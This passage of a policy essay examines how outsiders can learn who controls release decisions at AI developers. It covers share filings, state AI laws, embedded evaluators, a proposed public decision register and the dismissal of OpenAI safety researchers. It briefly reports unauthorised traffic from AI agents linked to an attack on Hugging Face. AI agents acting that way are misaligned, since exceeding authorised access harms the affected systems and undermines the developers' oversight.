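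One reasonable defence of SaferAI's approach is that a rating loses little by ignoring share classes if leaders' beliefs usually decide what a developer does. But SaferAI has not shown that its own criteria predict decisions either, and it leaves the link between written commitments and actual practice to future research. Anthropic had the highest governance score of the 12 companies, but the score was for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped the promise to pause.

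Both ratings could cover the main facts about control by also asking who can stop a release and who can remove that person or body. At Meta, the answer to both is ultimately Zuckerberg. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and the Foundation's board chooses the committee. For most American developers, an assessor could find these answers in an afternoon, and they would be more informative than "For-profit company".

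### What each source of disclosure reveals

The table compares what outsiders can learn from the main sources. The last row is a proposal.

| Source | Votes | Contracts | State links | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share filing | Yes, in detail | The largest, with some terms blacked out | Large state shareholders and known regulatory risks | Rarely |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | The process, but not the person |
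| New York's RAISE Act | Main owners, but not their voting power | No | Only if a state is a main owner | The process, but not the person |
| EU code of practice | No | No | No | Who is responsible for managing risks, mostly for officials to read |
| Ownership register | Large holders, where a register exists | No | Large state holders | No |
| Audit under the White House accord | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if auditors check who approved a release |
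| Evaluator inside the developer | No | Only what staff share | Only what staff share | Often, but the developer may redact it |
| Governance map and decision register | Only as a power to overrule | Only as a power to overrule | Only as a power to overrule | Yes, by name |

Share filings are by far the best source on votes, as Anthropic's showed. They also lead to quicker updates, because a listed American company must normally report a director's departure within four business days. This would help an assessor notice a vacancy like the one on Anthropic's board in 2026. The rule does not clearly cover the Trust's trustees and does not apply to OpenAI while the company remains private.

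California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they manage risks from models that only their own staff use. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar safety rules. In its amended form, large developers would also have to tell a new state office who their main owners are, though a list of owners would not show who appoints the directors.

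Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and assign responsibility for managing serious risks. An official who reads a full framework may learn who can approve a release, but the public sees at most a summary.

Safety frameworks can include details that a share filing leaves out, such as who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy, quoted in SaferAI's study, said that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would "make the ultimate determination". Under the policy, the trustees would also receive the decision and the safeguards report before a release. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, so an assessor would have to check whether the new one keeps these rules.

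The value of an ownership register depends on how it defines control. Britain's public register lists people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who can appoint or remove a majority of its board. Anthropic is not British, but the same test would identify its founders for their votes and its trustees for their right to appoint directors. It would leave out Amazon and Google, which each own less than 15%. An assessor would thus learn more about control from two entries on a register than from a long list of shareholders. The United States has no equivalent public register, and in March 2025 it stopped requiring American companies to report their owners even to the Treasury's private database.

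The audits under the White House accord have barely begun. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could check whether the person who approved a release had the authority to do so, but the public would benefit only if the auditor published the answer.

Hashim and colleagues also describe three proposed federal laws, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Forecasters would then have to predict the regulator's decisions as well as the company's, though a formal approval would at least leave a record of who granted it.

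### Evaluators inside the developers

An evaluator who works inside a developer can learn things that no filing contains, such as who objected to a release and whether anyone listened. Like stock analysts with connections to the companies they cover, these evaluators may therefore forecast better than other outsiders, but how much everyone else learns depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

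In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The four assessors embedded at OpenAI can also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These terms go beyond the frameworks that SaferAI reviewed, in which all 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But a narrow redaction could still remove the name of the person who approved a release, which may be what a forecaster most wants to know.

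Rosenbacke and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors and find them much weaker. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, and can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally block the bank's actions. In their view, Anthropic's plan gives evaluators only access. They propose paying evaluators from a pool funded by all participating developers and letting them halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

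For outsiders trying to predict what a developer will do, a supervisor's right to publish probably matters more than the power to stop a release. Supervisors who could halt a release would make developers safer if they used that power well, but outsiders would then have to forecast the supervisors' decisions too. Those decisions can be hard to predict. In banking, for example, Swiss supervisors had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, yet they never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

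### A public register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three disclosures that a developer could start making without waiting for competitors or a new law. A governance map would list who can stop training, a release or a running AI agent, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. A decision register would record who made each important decision. The developer would also publish how long each new generation of its models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

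Suppose testers warn that a new model is unusually good at hacking, and a manager wants to release it anyway. Before the release, the developer would record who made the decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker and said whether anyone had objected and what happened. The objectors' names would stay private so that junior staff could speak up without risking their careers.

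The register would also have to cover earlier choices that make a release hard to stop, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Otherwise a company could record a careful final decision but leave out the important choices that came before it. AI agents that keep running on old instructions would need a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

The building time would run from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The checking time would cover a review whose contents the reviewers had fixed in advance. For example, a developer might take ten months to build one model and three to check it, then four months to build the next and five to check it. Outsiders would see the change as a warning that checking was falling behind, especially if work on a third model began while reviewers still had unanswered questions about the second. The second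 review's length would not by itself show that the model was unsafe, and a quick review can be thorough.

OpenAI's experience before the attack on Hugging Face shows why delays in checking matter. Its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. A register of when staff first classified the traffic, and who decided it was minor, could have revealed that delay, while published building and checking times might not have done so.

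The proposal would add two kinds of information to a share filing. The first is how voting power connects to specific decisions. Anthropic's filing shows that the Trust elects four of seven directors, but a governance map would have to state whether those directors must approve a risky release, or even be told about it. The second is how the same people have used their discretion before. For OpenAI, for example, the map would show how many models the safety committee has reviewed, so readers could judge how rare its two known requests for a delay were.

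A register could also let researchers test whether ownership information improves forecasts. The test described earlier would need about 350 independent forecasts in each group. If five developers each published 20 decisions a year, forecasters would have 100 a year and could reach 350 in three and a half years. That estimate is optimistic because decisions at the same company are rarely independent, but this approach would still be far better than waiting for a few dramatic cases.

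The register would describe how a decision is normally made, but the share filing would still be needed because ownership terms determine who would win if founders, directors and investors fought over that decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the theories behind their proposal do not prove that it would work. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may benefit if the proposal is adopted.

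### What staff can tell outsiders

Until developers publish such records, outsiders often depend on employees to explain who made a decision and why. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar provisions, but China has no system to protect people who report AI safety problems.

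The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 4.7 and 5.7, and the other five developers scored 1 or less. No company earned points for checking whether an employee suffered retaliation in the year after an investigation.

Good rules do not necessarily determine what happens in a dispute. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

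The researchers rejected this account in an open letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) lists the letter's recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

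Both accounts could be true if the researchers shared information for safety reasons and also broke a rule. Outsiders would need to know which rule applied, whether OpenAI had authorised the exchanges, and whether it treats similar breaches the same way when safety is not involved. A month later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, so it evidently did not object to METR itself. That is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but also with OpenAI wanting to control what evaluators hear.

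California's protections may not have helped in this case, even if the researchers' account is correct, because they cover reports to the authorities and through internal channels, and METR is a private nonprofit. An employee who answers an evaluator's questions also may not be reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If developers want outsiders to trust embedded evaluators, they need to tell staff in advance what they can share with those evaluators.

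The researchers said they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, forecasters will lose information whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing all three. Forecasters should also be slower to treat silence from OpenAI's staff as a sign that nobody objects to a decision.

### Objections to more disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as the price of a computing contract or the details of an unreleased model, because a competitor could use it. These reasons rarely apply to the votes needed to remove a trustee or the name of the executive who approves releases. Contracts are a harder case, but a developer could often publish the relevant term without the price. For example, Anthropic could say whether any of its funding depends on releasing a model by a certain date without disclosing any revenue target.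 California's law similarly requires a developer that removes sensitive material from a safety document to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

Security is a more serious objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a governance map shows where to apply pressure. Someone who knows that one employee can stop a release knows whom to bribe, threaten or hack. The added risk is small for Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg, whose power is already well known, but greater for a little-known safety manager. This is a good reason to publish only senior names and to give more than one person the power to stop a release.

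Naming people can also distort their decisions. Surgeons can lower their published death rates by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive who expects public blame may likewise choose whatever is easiest to defend. At an AI developer, that executive could delay a release needlessly or approve one that copies what every competitor has just done. Judging executives on the evidence they had at the time would reduce the problem but not remove it.

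Disclosure can also become a formality, when a company keeps publishing a safety framework but makes it less informative. In a February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that reviewed its work, while a later version refers to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI recommends that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, which would make such revisions easier to spot.

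Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent empty answers by asking for a name, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that has been used or tested. Companies could still make themselves look good by, for example, logging trivial objections or starting to count building time late. The number of halted releases is also hard to interpret, since many halts could mean careful supervision or careless development. The share of decisions that changed after a challenge would be more useful, provided someone independent checked a sample of the records.

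The hardest problem to fix is that the most detailed disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so a company can leave out facts that matter to the public but not to its share price. The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law requires companies to disclose so little about it.

Safety laws already use a better test, which is whether a model could cause catastrophic harm rather than whether it could move a share price. But they apply that test to models and safety procedures, and hardly at all to control. California could change this with a short amendment requiring each large developer to name who can stop a release, who can remove or overrule that person or group, and any supplier or government with a contractual right to intervene. Developers should also have to report changes within days. Otherwise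 the information could be out of date, like the Future of Life Institute's entry on Anthropic.
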